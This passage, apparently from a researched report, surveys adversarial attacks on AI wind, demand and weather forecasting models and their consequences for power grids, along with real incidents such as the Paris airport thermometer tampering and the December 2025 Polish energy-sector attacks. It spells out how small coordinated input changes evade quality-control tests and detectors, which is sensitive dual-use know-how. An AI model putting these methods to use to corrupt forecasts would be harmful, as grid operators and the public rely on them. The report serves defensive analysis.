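The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18 but an ordinary average of 0.5.

With ordinary training, the wind-farm model scored at least 0.78 against every bounded or targeted attack. The national model never scored above 0.10, and against targeted attacks it scored 0.01 or less, even for the zigzag. Adversarial training raised the national model's scores to between 0.46 and 0.79.

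The performance score measures damage relative to each model's ordinary error, so the same additional error lowers an inaccurate model's score less than an accurate one's. This is a weakness when comparing models. Calculated changes added 2.4 percentage points to the wind-farm model's error. Its ordinary error was 12.9%, which gives a score of about 0.83. With an ordinary error of 5.24%, the same increase would give a score of only 0.63. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the two ordinarily trained models.

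### Why the national model was easier to mislead

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the number of inputs. The attacker could alter only eight wind speeds for a wind farm, but tens of thousands for Germany. This is plausible because many small effects add up when they all push in one direction, as in the explanation of the Swiss results. To shift a forecast by 40% of capacity with changes of 0.5 m/s, each wind speed needs an effect of only about 0.002% of capacity per m/s if there are 42,500 of them, but 10% if there are eight.

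The wind-farm model also responded in a physically sensible way. In one example, its forecast closely followed the attacker's pattern only when the allowed changes reached twenty times the usual limit, or roughly 10 m/s. At that point, the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast. The attacker had to supply rising wind speeds to make the model predict rising output, and changes that large would be easy to spot.

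The difference between the two models' results could have other explanations. The models used different kinds of network and data from different countries. The wind-farm model also used 12 hours of genuine output measurements, while the national model used only the maps. Heinrich and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time.

*Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, by Yang, Liang and colleagues, suggests that a model can be vulnerable even if it has few inputs. They attacked a model that predicts wind speed one to three hours ahead from the previous four hours of data. Changing the inputs by at most 1% moved the one-hour forecast by an average of 13% and the three-hour forecast by 36%. With a 5% limit, the average shifts were 66% and 114%. Low wind speeds inflate these percentages, but the shifts were also large in absolute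 terms. In one set of spring tests, the wind averaged 4.2 m/s, so a 5% change was about 0.2 m/s, yet the one-hour forecast moved by 2.2 m/s. The absolute errors were larger in strong winds, when turbines produce the most power.

Even a sound model can make a large forecast error when its data are badly wrong. In *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked an LSTM that forecasts the output of a single Chinese turbine. Their strongest white-box attack raised its mean absolute percentage error from 12.9% to 49%. But that attack changed the wind speeds by about 21%, and because the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, a real increase of that size could raise a turbine's output by more than 70%. Much of the error may therefore come from the false wind speeds rather than a flaw in the model.

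### Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal values, written θ, to make its average error on past data as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the average error small after an attacker has done the worst the limit allows:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximize over δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the untargeted attack. For each training example, the computer searches for the change δ that raises the current model's error the most. The outer part then adjusts θ to reduce the error on these altered examples. This adjustment alters which changes are most harmful, so the computer has to search again in every round of training. The same formula applies to demand forecasters, with temperatures in place of wind speeds.

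For small changes, the most an attacker can shift a forecast is the limit on each change multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the model's sensitivities to each input. Adversarial training reduces that sum. It also makes the model somewhat less accurate, because the model can no longer rely on thousands of tiny influences scattered across the map, some of which may have carried real information about the wind.

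The national model's error under attack fell from 46.18% to 7.77%. Heinrich and colleagues trained it only on untargeted attacks, but it also became much harder to steer toward a chosen pattern. Before the training, at least three quarters of the test cases scored below 0.000001 for resistance to each of the four patterns. Afterwards, at least three quarters scored above 0.55, though the attacks still succeeded in individual cases.

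The protection also raised the error on unaltered data from 5.24% to 6.22% of capacity, an increase of almost a fifth. With 68.1 GW of onshore wind, that adds 0.7 GW of error in normal operation, which an operator might have to cover with more reserve. The wind-farm model had little room for improvement. Its error under attack fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and its error on unaltered data rose by about as much.

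If these percentages are treated as simple averages, adversarial training would reduce the national model's overall error only if someone falsified the data more than about one hour in forty, and no operator is likely to face attacks that often. The better argument for adversarial training is that shortages come from rare, very large errors. An operator may accept slightly worse forecasts every day to avoid one that is wrong by 31 GW.

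The defence is also less certain to work against attacks that differ from those used in training. Heinrich and colleagues tested the national model with the same limit and basic attack method they had used to train it. Min and colleagues write that adversarial training often performs poorly when the size of the changes varies. According to *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it can also take a lot of computation for large forecasting models and may fit them too closely to known attacks.

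An alternative is to clean the data before they reach the forecasting model. Min and colleagues trained a separate network to turn altered inputs back into the originals, using alterations of several sizes. In *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, cleaning reduced the turbine model's error under the white-box attack from 49% to 18.7%, and added only 0.4 percentage points to its error on genuine data. Under a black-box attack, calculated on a substitute model, the error was lower before cleaning, at 33.8%, but cleaning reduced it only to 24.4%. The cleaning network had been trained only on white-box attacks, so it too worked best against the kind of attack it was trained on. However, *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar network consistently outperformed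 adversarial training.

A company that distrusts its data could also leave out the suspect values. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) applies the same worst-case idea to missing data by training wind power models to forecast well whichever inputs are absent. These models did about as well as standard methods of filling in missing values when the gaps were very short, and significantly better when they were longer.

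### From a false wind forecast to a shortage

Heinrich and colleagues did not simulate a grid, so their results are not direct evidence about power cuts. Their calculated attacks also assumed white-box access to the forecasting model and the ability to alter the wind speed anywhere on the map. The 46% error is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect to achieve.

Operators have usually settled the day-ahead unit commitment more than eight hours in advance, so a false eight-hour forecast would mainly interfere with the intraday revision. It could hide an earlier error until slow plants no longer had time to start. But control rooms also receive measurements of actual wind output, and a discrepancy of 31 GW would be obvious within the first hour. A false forecast that started near the true output and drifted away later would be harder to notice.

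The German weather service publishes its wind forecasts openly, so a power company could download a second copy by a separate route and compare the copies. Any difference would reveal tampering, however small and well chosen the changes were. This check would fail if the data were already false when the weather service published them.

Other researchers have tested the effects of false renewable forecasts on simulated grids. In *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023), the attacker alters weather data that a power company gets from an online forecasting service. On a standard test network with 30 connection points, the false forecasts caused severe economic losses and, in some cases, what the study calls a collapse of the power system. A companion study by Ruan, Yang and colleagues, *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*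 (2023), coordinated the false data across several sites and hours on a network with 39 connection points. It included black-box attacks, varied the share of renewable power, and reported enormous losses and even collapse.

These results show that false weather data can do serious damage in a simulated grid, but they are weak evidence about blackouts. The 30-point study examined the effects on optimal power flow, a calculation of the cheapest way to run the plants without overloading the lines. It can show that the available plants cannot meet demand. By itself, it does not model the seconds in which automatic reserve and relays act, so it can't show whether the result would be load shedding or an uncontrolled collapse.

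An attacker may also have to get past a program that looks for altered data. In *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks whether weather inputs fit those from neighbouring periods, then designed an attack that takes the detector into account. The attacker can give more weight to damage or to staying hidden. The team judged that its attack balanced the two well, but the attack used the detector's own calculations, which a real attacker might not have.

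### Solar forecasts

Attacks on solar forecasts have received less attention than attacks on wind forecasts. Wang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Investigation of Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability in Smart Grids*, call attacks on solar radiation forecasts largely unexplored. An early study by Tang, Mao and Nelms (2021) found that calculated changes to the input data could strongly distort such forecasts. Adversarial training again made the model more robust but less accurate.

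The sun's position limits what an attacker can achieve. Anyone can calculate how much sunlight a clear sky would allow at a given place and hour, so a forecast of more than that, or of any solar output at night, is plainly false. An attacker could use false data to make a cloudy noon look sunny, but could not credibly fake a forecast of solar power for a winter evening, when German demand is high and the sun has set.

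Forecasters may also cope better with bad weather data if they have other information to use. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, tested six models on simulated solar plants in five American climate zones, using weather forecasts with realistic, unintentional errors. Models that processed the data as a sequence withstood medium and large errors better than one based on decision trees. In the cases the researchers examined in detail, the models tended to rely less on the corrupted forecasts and more on past observations and the position of the sun. An attacker who controls only the weather feed cannot change either of those, but errors tailored to a particular model could still do more harm than the unintentional ones in this test.

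## Altered observations and AI weather models

In the studies of demand and wind forecasts, the attacker changed weather data on its way to the power company. An attacker could also tamper earlier, with the observations a weather centre uses to make its forecast. Every company that relies on the centre would then receive the same false forecast.

Falsified weather data has become a more pressing concern because weather centres have begun to use AI models. Researchers have found that some of these models respond very strongly to tiny, coordinated changes in their starting data.

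### Equations and learned patterns

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes. Repeating this calculation until the forecast covers several days requires a supercomputer.

An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how one global weather map tends to follow another. In use, it starts from the latest map, predicts the next one and then continues from its own prediction, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. GenCast, an AI model from Google, moves forward 12 hours at a time:

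state in 12 hours = f(state now, state 12 hours ago)

GenCast predicts the state of the atmosphere, which is the full set of temperatures, winds, pressures and other values on a global grid. Each step covers 12 hours, so a two-day forecast takes four steps. GenCast begins each step with random noise and gradually refines it into a predicted state, so every run gives a slightly different forecast. A set of runs is called an ensemble, and the differences between them show how uncertain the forecast is.

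AI weather models take much less computing power to run than physics-based ones. According to TechSpot, an American AI model completes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes using 0.3% of the computing power its physics-based counterpart needs, not counting training. Both kinds of model normally start from the merged picture of the atmosphere that data assimilation produces, so false observations could affect either.

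### Which weather centres use AI

At least two major weather centres use AI models in their daily operations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services across Europe, began test runs of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in October 2023. The system became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, which runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). The centre upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026.

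ECMWF's AI ensemble outperforms physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, according to the ECMWF Newsletter's *ECMWF's ensemble AI forecasts became operational this month* (2025). These measures include surface temperature, which matters most for electricity demand. However, the AI ensemble's maps are less detailed.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three systems. The first produces a single AI forecast. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) say they made it by further training a Google DeepMind model to imitate NOAA's physics-based model. The second is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts, and the third combines these with the physics-based ensemble, for a total of 62 forecasts. In early tests, the combination consistently did better than either ensemble alone, according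 to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

Both centres still use their physics-based models, and neither uses GenCast as its operational model. Results for GenCast therefore don't necessarily apply to the forecasts that power companies receive.

### False storms and hidden heat

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin tested how far small changes in GenCast's starting data could alter its forecasts. They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and a random time in 2022 for each. They tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. They counted weather as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by an amount that only about one year in a hundred would exceed.

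Imgrund and colleagues could change every value on the grid, more than 5 million at each of two times, but only by minute amounts. The figure in the study's summary, less than 0.1% of the measurements, is the size of the changes, not the share of values changed. The typical size of the added noise, measured by its standard deviation, was limited to 0.25% of the normal error in the short-range forecast that data assimilation starts from. If that forecast's temperature is typically wrong by 1°C, the limit is 0.0025°C. The limit applies to the average over the whole globe, so the changes at some points may have been larger.

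| Forecast variable | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The increase in wind speed alone is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Places farther from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, but these also stayed below the limit.

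The explanation is probably the same as for the Swiss demand forecasts, but on a far larger scale. GenCast's two starting states contain about 10 million values. If the effects of changing them simply add up, the total effect of coordinated changes grows with the number of values, while that of random changes grows only with its square root, roughly 3,200. Coordinated changes could therefore have thousands of times the effect of random changes of the same size.

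Small errors also grow in the real atmosphere, but an error of a few thousandths of a degree would not normally grow to 25 degrees within two days. The altered forecasts therefore reflect GenCast's behavior more than the weather's. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also uses GenCast, similarly distinguishes physically plausible changes from adversarial ones that exploit flaws in the model.

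Imgrund and colleagues also hid real extreme weather. Using data from two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020, they made GenCast predict that the storm would rain itself out before reaching land. In another test, they moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

Their third example, the European heat wave of 2006, is the most relevant to electricity. They tried to remove the heat from the forecast for the eastern part of the affected area, and it disappeared from neighbouring areas too. A power company that relied on this forecast would underestimate demand for air conditioning. But the false forecast also showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea in summer, which any forecaster would question. Imgrund and colleagues think that aiming for a particular temperature, instead of the lowest possible one, would avoid this.

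### What quality control can catch

Weather centres check observations before they use them. One type of check compares a reading with others nearby and with earlier ones. Another compares it with the best available estimate. In simple form, the second check rejects a reading if

|observation − earlier forecast| > c × √(observation error variance + forecast error variance)

where the centre chooses c. If both typical errors are 1°C and c is 4, the check rejects readings more than 5.7°C from the forecast. Meteorologists designed these checks to catch broken instruments and garbled messages. A thermometer that someone has heated by ten degrees might fail them, but a change of a few thousandths of a degree would not.

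Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, which assumes that a weather centre knows exactly how much noise its data normally contain and looks for any excess. No real centre knows this. The test caught about 3.1% of the attacks on wind forecasts, 3.0% of those on temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. Two older attack methods needed larger changes to produce extreme forecasts. The test caught more than 95% of their attacks, except for one method's attacks on temperature, of which it caught 46%.

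The excess is so hard to find because it is roughly a thousandth of the random fluctuation in the measured variance. The variances of independent noise add up, so noise with 0.08% of the normal standard deviation raises the total variance by 0.0008², which is less than one part in a million. Even without an attack, the measured variance of 5 million random values fluctuates by about √(2/5,000,000), or 0.06%.

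The test measured only the amount of noise, not its pattern. A better detector might check for winds that don't fit the surrounding pressure, for example, because the attack was not required to preserve such physical relations. Imgrund and colleagues suggest this, but warn that genuine measurements don't fit perfectly either. Extreme weather is also unusual by definition, so a sensitive detector could raise false alarms when the forecast matters most.

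### From the merged picture back to a satellite

The attack requires full knowledge of the forecasting model. An attacker is more likely to have this for a weather model than for a power company's private software, because developers publish many of the leading weather models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of both of ECMWF's AIFS models. If a model were secret, an attacker would have to learn from its forecasts, which would be slow for a model that runs every 12 hours. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for such an attack, would take 500 days.

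The assumption that the attacker can change the merged picture of the atmosphere is more questionable. An attacker could change only some of the observations, which the centre would check and combine with all the others. Imgrund and colleagues allow for this by basing their limit on a single satellite. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's data assimilation, so each has an average influence of roughly 1%, and the limit is a quarter of that. Satellites supply about 90% of the data, and one in a polar orbit can scan the whole Earth in about 12 hours.

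This reasoning makes the size of the changes plausible, but not their pattern, and the attack works only if the right values rise and fall. Weather satellites mostly measure radiation, and data assimilation uses those measurements to infer temperature and humidity through deep layers of air. It also blends each reading with many others, so much of a finely tuned pattern could disappear. Imgrund and colleagues consider their limit conservative and note that newer AI systems are starting to use observations directly, without a separate assimilation step. But they did not send false satellite readings through a working assimilation system, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

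The most harmful changes depend on the state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows until the readings arrive, so an attacker would also have to calculate them from an earlier forecast. Newer forecasts would then replace the false one unless the tampering continued. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but point out that data assimilation could also help the attacker by carrying part of an earlier error into the next forecast.

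In September 2014, hackers compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted the agency's satellite images, according to *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An interruption like this is much easier to notice than slightly false data.

### Whether to delay AI forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather centres should delay the large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. ECMWF's AI models were already operational when the study appeared at a conference in October 2025, and NOAA launched its own two months later.

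Forecasts depend on data from many countries, so it is hard to fully trust every source. By the study's count, American agencies operate 49 of the contributing satellites, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. Even a trusted operator can be hacked without noticing. Using only a few trusted sources would make the attack harder but could also make every forecast less accurate.

Running a physics-based model alongside the AI model is a more practical safeguard, and both centres already do so. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate. If a centre consulted the physics-based forecast only when the AI model predicted extreme weather, it would miss an attack that hides a storm. When the two forecasts disagree, the AI model may still be right, because GenCast can predict some extreme events earlier and more accurately.

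The first objection doesn't apply to a centre that runs both models all the time and compares every forecast. The second objection is more serious, but a power company doesn't have to know which forecast is right. If one model predicts 0°C for the next evening and the other 10°C, the company can schedule extra plants until the disagreement is resolved. A change tailored to an AI model would probably have little effect on a physics-based one, although none of the three 2025 studies of altered starting data tested this.

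Averaging the two kinds of forecast protects less than comparing them. NOAA's combined ensemble contains equal numbers of AI and physics-based forecasts. If false data made all the AI forecasts 10°C too warm and left the others unchanged, the average would be 5°C too warm. Even a 3°C error could cause forecasters to underestimate French demand by up to 7.2 GW. However, the individual forecasts would split into two groups, which should alert anyone who compares them.

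An ensemble made with only one AI model offers less protection. GenCast's random noise made the attack harder, but the altered data still shifted the median of a five-member ensemble. If all the forecasts start from the same false data, they can show the same wrong weather, which makes it look certain. Imgrund and colleagues did not test operational ensembles, which are larger and usually vary the starting data as well.

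The choice of AI model could also matter. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports how five models responded when researchers added random noise to their starting data. Aurora and SFNO tended to remove the noise and return to realistic weather, but the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. When the noise was ten times as strong, SFNO's forecasts quickly deteriorated, while Aurora's remained stable. A model that filters out random noise may still be vulnerable to coordinated changes, so it would need to be tested against those too.

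Imgrund and colleagues say that adversarial training, which made the German wind forecaster much harder to mislead, would probably require too much computation for a global weather model or make it less accurate. They recommend that developers at least measure how well new models withstand attacks, as they already measure accuracy.

### How realistic limits weaken the attack

Two other studies from 2025 examined what happens when false data have to look natural. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) attacked two smaller AI models with full knowledge of how they worked. One predicts daily weather at 1,320 points across North America. The researchers tried to change its temperature forecast for a chosen city by 9 to 10 degrees without changing the forecasts for other places. They penalized changes that would disturb the natural pattern of the data, and varied the strength of the penalty.

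| Strength of the penalty | Average change to the starting data | Distance from the intended forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 45% | 104% |
| 0.00001 | 8% | 121% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 152% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 541% |

The table shows both quantities relative to the attack without a penalty. A moderate penalty reduced the changes by 92% but made the attack only slightly less precise. Under the strictest penalty, the forecast missed the attacker's target by more than five times as much. Realistic limits can therefore defeat the attack only if they are very tight.

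*FABLE* also reports less discouraging detection results for the second model, a version of FourCastNet with a coarse global grid. Three standard detection programs caught 7%, 53% and 95% of the altered inputs. About a third of the most sensitive program's alarms were false, and that share would be much larger in a weather centre, where nearly all data are genuine.

Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet on a much finer grid. With no limits on how they changed the starting data, they made its one-day temperature forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. They concede that a meteorologist could easily spot such changes. Changing only the temperatures near the ground had a similar effect on the temperature forecast.

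When the researchers also confined the changes to South America and required them to be smooth, the forecast there shifted but did not reach the intended temperatures. They suspect the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas.

The study describes the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. In the South American attack, the changes totaled about a tenth of the noise, but they were confined to one variable on about 6% of the grid, while the noise covered all 20 weather variables across the whole globe. By the study's formula, the changes at those points were on average about twice as large as the noise, so they might be much easier to notice than one would expect from the total.

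The GenCast attack may have achieved so much with smaller changes because it could alter every variable everywhere on Earth at two times, while the South American attack could alter only 60,000 temperatures. An attacker who controls a few weather stations is closer to the South American case. One who controls a satellite might come closer to the GenCast case, if the pattern of changes survived data assimilation.

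### The missing link to the power grid

No study appears to have traced the effects of altered observations through an AI weather model to a power system. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. They altered forecasts from GraphCast so that storm-tracking software reported a different path for a tropical cyclone. In one example, they shifted Hurricane Maria's predicted path towards a region with many oil refineries. They suggest that an attacker could profit from the resulting turmoil in energy markets, but they did not simulate a market or a grid.

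Studies of power systems start at a later step. Chao and colleagues, for example, traced the effect of false weather inputs through a demand forecast to the restart of a local network, but they assumed the inputs were already false. Combining such results with the GenCast study would mean assuming that the false weather persists through every step in between.

The temperature changes in the GenCast study would be large enough to cause significant errors in demand forecasts. Winter demand in the Paris region rises by roughly 300 MW for each degree the temperature falls, so a forecast 10°C too warm for that region alone would lead forecasters to underestimate demand by about 3 GW, as much as France's forecasting error of 5 January 2026. But a sudden change of 10°C would stand out against the previous forecast and those of other weather centres. A false forecast made two days ahead would also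 have to last through several updates to influence the day-ahead choice of power plants, and through several more to keep the company from correcting that choice.

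## Two real attacks: a Paris thermometer and Polish power plants

On two evenings in April 2026, a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a sudden rise in temperature that no neighbouring station recorded. Météo-France, the national weather service, suspects tampering, and the likely motive was a bet. On 29 December 2025, intruders damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms across Poland. Neither case involved both weather data and a power system, but together they give some idea of what attackers do in practice, which simulations cannot.

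### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket, an American betting platform, took bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris and settled them using the airport's thermometer alone. The price of a bet reflects how likely traders think it is to win, as Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains. A bet they give a 20% chance costs about 20 cents and pays a dollar if it wins.

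On 6 April the thermometer's reading stayed around 18°C all afternoon, jumped to roughly 22°C in the early evening, and then fell back. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) says the rise began at about 6:30 p.m. and took 12 minutes. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 that day.

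The jump on 15 April was larger. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The jump came between 9 and 9:30 p.m., and half an hour later the reading was back where it had started. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's maximum. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that a trader bought such contracts shortly before the jump and made 180 times the stake. If this was the same person, the stake was about $120.

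Bets on the two days totaled roughly $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month.

### How people noticed

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first jump the same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company in Paris, received an automatic alert on his phone. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the airport's instruments record certain conditions, so he watches them closely. But some people on Infoclimat's forum suggested an innocent cause, user error. They focused on the bets only after the second jump, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*.

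The rapid rise was suspicious because air normally cools in the evening, but it does not prove tampering. A change of wind can warm a place even faster. In January 1943, a warm wind raised the temperature in Spearfish, South Dakota, by about 27°C in two minutes.

The humidity reading gave a further clue. It plunged during the jump on 15 April, as one would expect if someone had heated the air around the instruments. Relative humidity compares the water vapour in the air with the most that air could hold at the same temperature:

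relative humidity = 100% × actual water vapour / maximum water vapour at that temperature

Air at 21.9°C can hold about 36% more water vapour than air at 16.9°C. If the relative humidity was 60% before the jump, heating the air without adding moisture would have lowered it to 44%. A faulty thermometer alone would normally leave the humidity reading unchanged, so the drop suggests that the air by the sensor really got warmer.

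A warm, dry wind could also raise the temperature and lower the humidity, but it would reach other stations too. On 6 April the stations around Paris stayed near 18°C, and Clubic reports that they recorded no shift in wind or humidity. No neighbouring station recorded the second jump.

A simple limit on how far a reading may differ from the forecast might have missed both jumps. The limit in the earlier example of weather centres' quality control was 5.7°C, and these readings were only about 4 and 5°C too high. Comparing them with nearby stations, or checking how fast they changed, would have easily exposed them, and computers can do both automatically.

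A single thermometer is therefore easy to alter but also easy to check. If Polymarket had used the median of three nearby stations, readings of 18, 18 and 22°C would have given 18°C, and heating one sensor would have won nothing. Instead, on 19 April the platform switched to a single station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. It did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea.

### What the investigation has established

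Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on both the readings and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Météo-France has not published those findings, but its case appears to rest on more than an odd temperature curve and well-timed bets.

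The sensor would have been easy to reach. It stood beside a public road behind a one-metre barrier, and no camera covered the area. After the suspicions arose, someone put a padlock on the door of its shelter. People online have blamed a hair dryer or a lighter, while Hallali thinks the precision of the second jump suggests a calibrated portable heater. Nobody has confirmed how it happened.

The prosecutor's office in Bobigny, near the airport, handled the case at first. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. On 16 July ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, which had no licence in France. It also noted that the platform did not verify the identity of its French and European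 users, which presumably makes it harder to find out who placed the bets.

No arrest or charge had become public by early December 2026. The offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

### What one thermometer could do to a demand forecast

This kind of tampering would have very little effect on the power supply. Météo-France's national temperature index averages 30 stations, so if one of them read 5°C too high, the average would rise by about 0.17°C. At the upper figure of 2,400 MW per degree, a demand forecast based on that average would be about 400 MW too low. That is far less than the 3,000 MW error of 5 January 2026, which did not involve tampering.

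Even 400 MW is an overestimate of the danger, because the two jumps lasted an hour or so at most, and companies plan the next day's generation using forecast temperatures rather than one evening's readings. Data assimilation would also dilute a single false reading. To make the whole country look three degrees too warm, someone would have to heat all 30 thermometers by three degrees for hours without anyone noticing. An attacker could change every value at once in a power company's weather feed, but would first have to break into it.

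However, the reward for altering a single reading is growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in climate and weather bets on Kalshi, another American platform, had grown by 500% in a year and was on pace to reach $1.1 billion annually. People who tamper with readings to win such bets want a particular number on a particular day and probably don't care about the grid, but they could still corrupt data that others rely on. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, use the readings from Charles de Gaulle for take-offs and landings.

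### Rain gauges and hacked weather agencies

Insurance has also given people a reason to falsify weather data. A US federal programme pays insured ranchers when an index of local rainfall falls far enough below normal. Two Colorado ranchers pleaded guilty to a conspiracy in which, in 2016 and 2017, gauges in Colorado and Kansas recorded less rain than fell. They agreed to pay about $6.6 million to settle the criminal and civil cases.

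Rain gauges are harder than thermometers to check against each other. A thunderstorm can soak one farm and miss the next, so a dry gauge beside a wet one is suspicious only if the difference persists. Stations are also sparse on the high plains, which gives each gauge more influence over the local index. A power company that relied on one wind mast in a remote area would have much the same problem.

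Officials sometimes have their own motives for tampering with instruments. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked air-quality monitors with cotton gauze to make the air look cleaner, and a court later sent them to prison. These monitors measured pollution rather than weather, but the case shows that the people responsible for an instrument may falsify its readings themselves, which a padlock or a secure data connection would not prevent.

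Intruders have also broken into weather agencies, though the known cases, including the 2014 attack on NOAA, involved theft or disruption rather than false data. Australia's cyber security agency reported in 2016 that a foreign intelligence service had entered the Bureau of Meteorology's network in 2015 and copied documents. Malware forced The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, to show recorded programmes for 90 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *Weather Channel Knocked Off-Air in Dangerous Precedent*.

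The Australian case is the most worrying of these for the power grid because intruders who can copy an agency's files may also be able to change some of them. The forecasting computers may have separate protection, however, and there is no public evidence that the intruders tried to change anything.

### The Polish attacks of December 2025

The attackers in Poland directly targeted industrial equipment and office computers. They struck shortly before New Year's Eve 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that produces both heat and electricity. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector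 Incident* revealed that they had also attacked a smaller heat and power plant that December.

| Target | What the attackers did | What happened to supply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged control equipment and cut contact with the local grid operators | The farms kept generating |
| Large plant heating almost half a million customers | Stole data, then tried to destroy files across its computer network | Security software blocked the destruction, and heating continued |
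| Smaller plant heating 50,000 residents | Shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system | Staff restored operation quickly, and heating continued |
| Manufacturing company | Ran a program that destroys files | No effect on energy supply |

The local grid operators lost the ability to monitor and control the wind and solar farms remotely. The turbines and panels kept producing power because they do not need a constant connection. The steam turbine at the smaller plant seems to have been the only generator the attackers stopped.

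CERT Polska says the attackers' level of access created a risk of interrupted generation at the farms, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped at once. Continental Europe's grid operators jointly keep enough fast reserve to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW. Thirty farms would have to be producing an average of 100 MW each to reach that figure, and most Polish wind and solar farms are smaller.

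Such an attack would be more dangerous if it hit more sites. The cybersecurity expert Roberto Setola points out in pv magazine's *Solar and the cyber winter* that 1,000 small operators with 3 MW each also add up to 3 GW. Small operators often lack security staff, and many use equipment from the same manufacturers, so a single flaw can affect a large number of sites. But the attackers would need to reach nearly all of them at about the same time, because if the sites failed one by one over a day, the grid operator could start other plants to replace them.

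CERT Polska traced the infrastructure behind the attacks to a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Western governments link to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (July 2026) reported that Britain and the European Union had formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The security companies ESET and Dragos had earlier linked the attacks with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a different Russian state group, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026). CERT Polska found some similarities with Sandworm's earlier tools but considered them too general to show whether Sandworm took part.

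### What AI contributed

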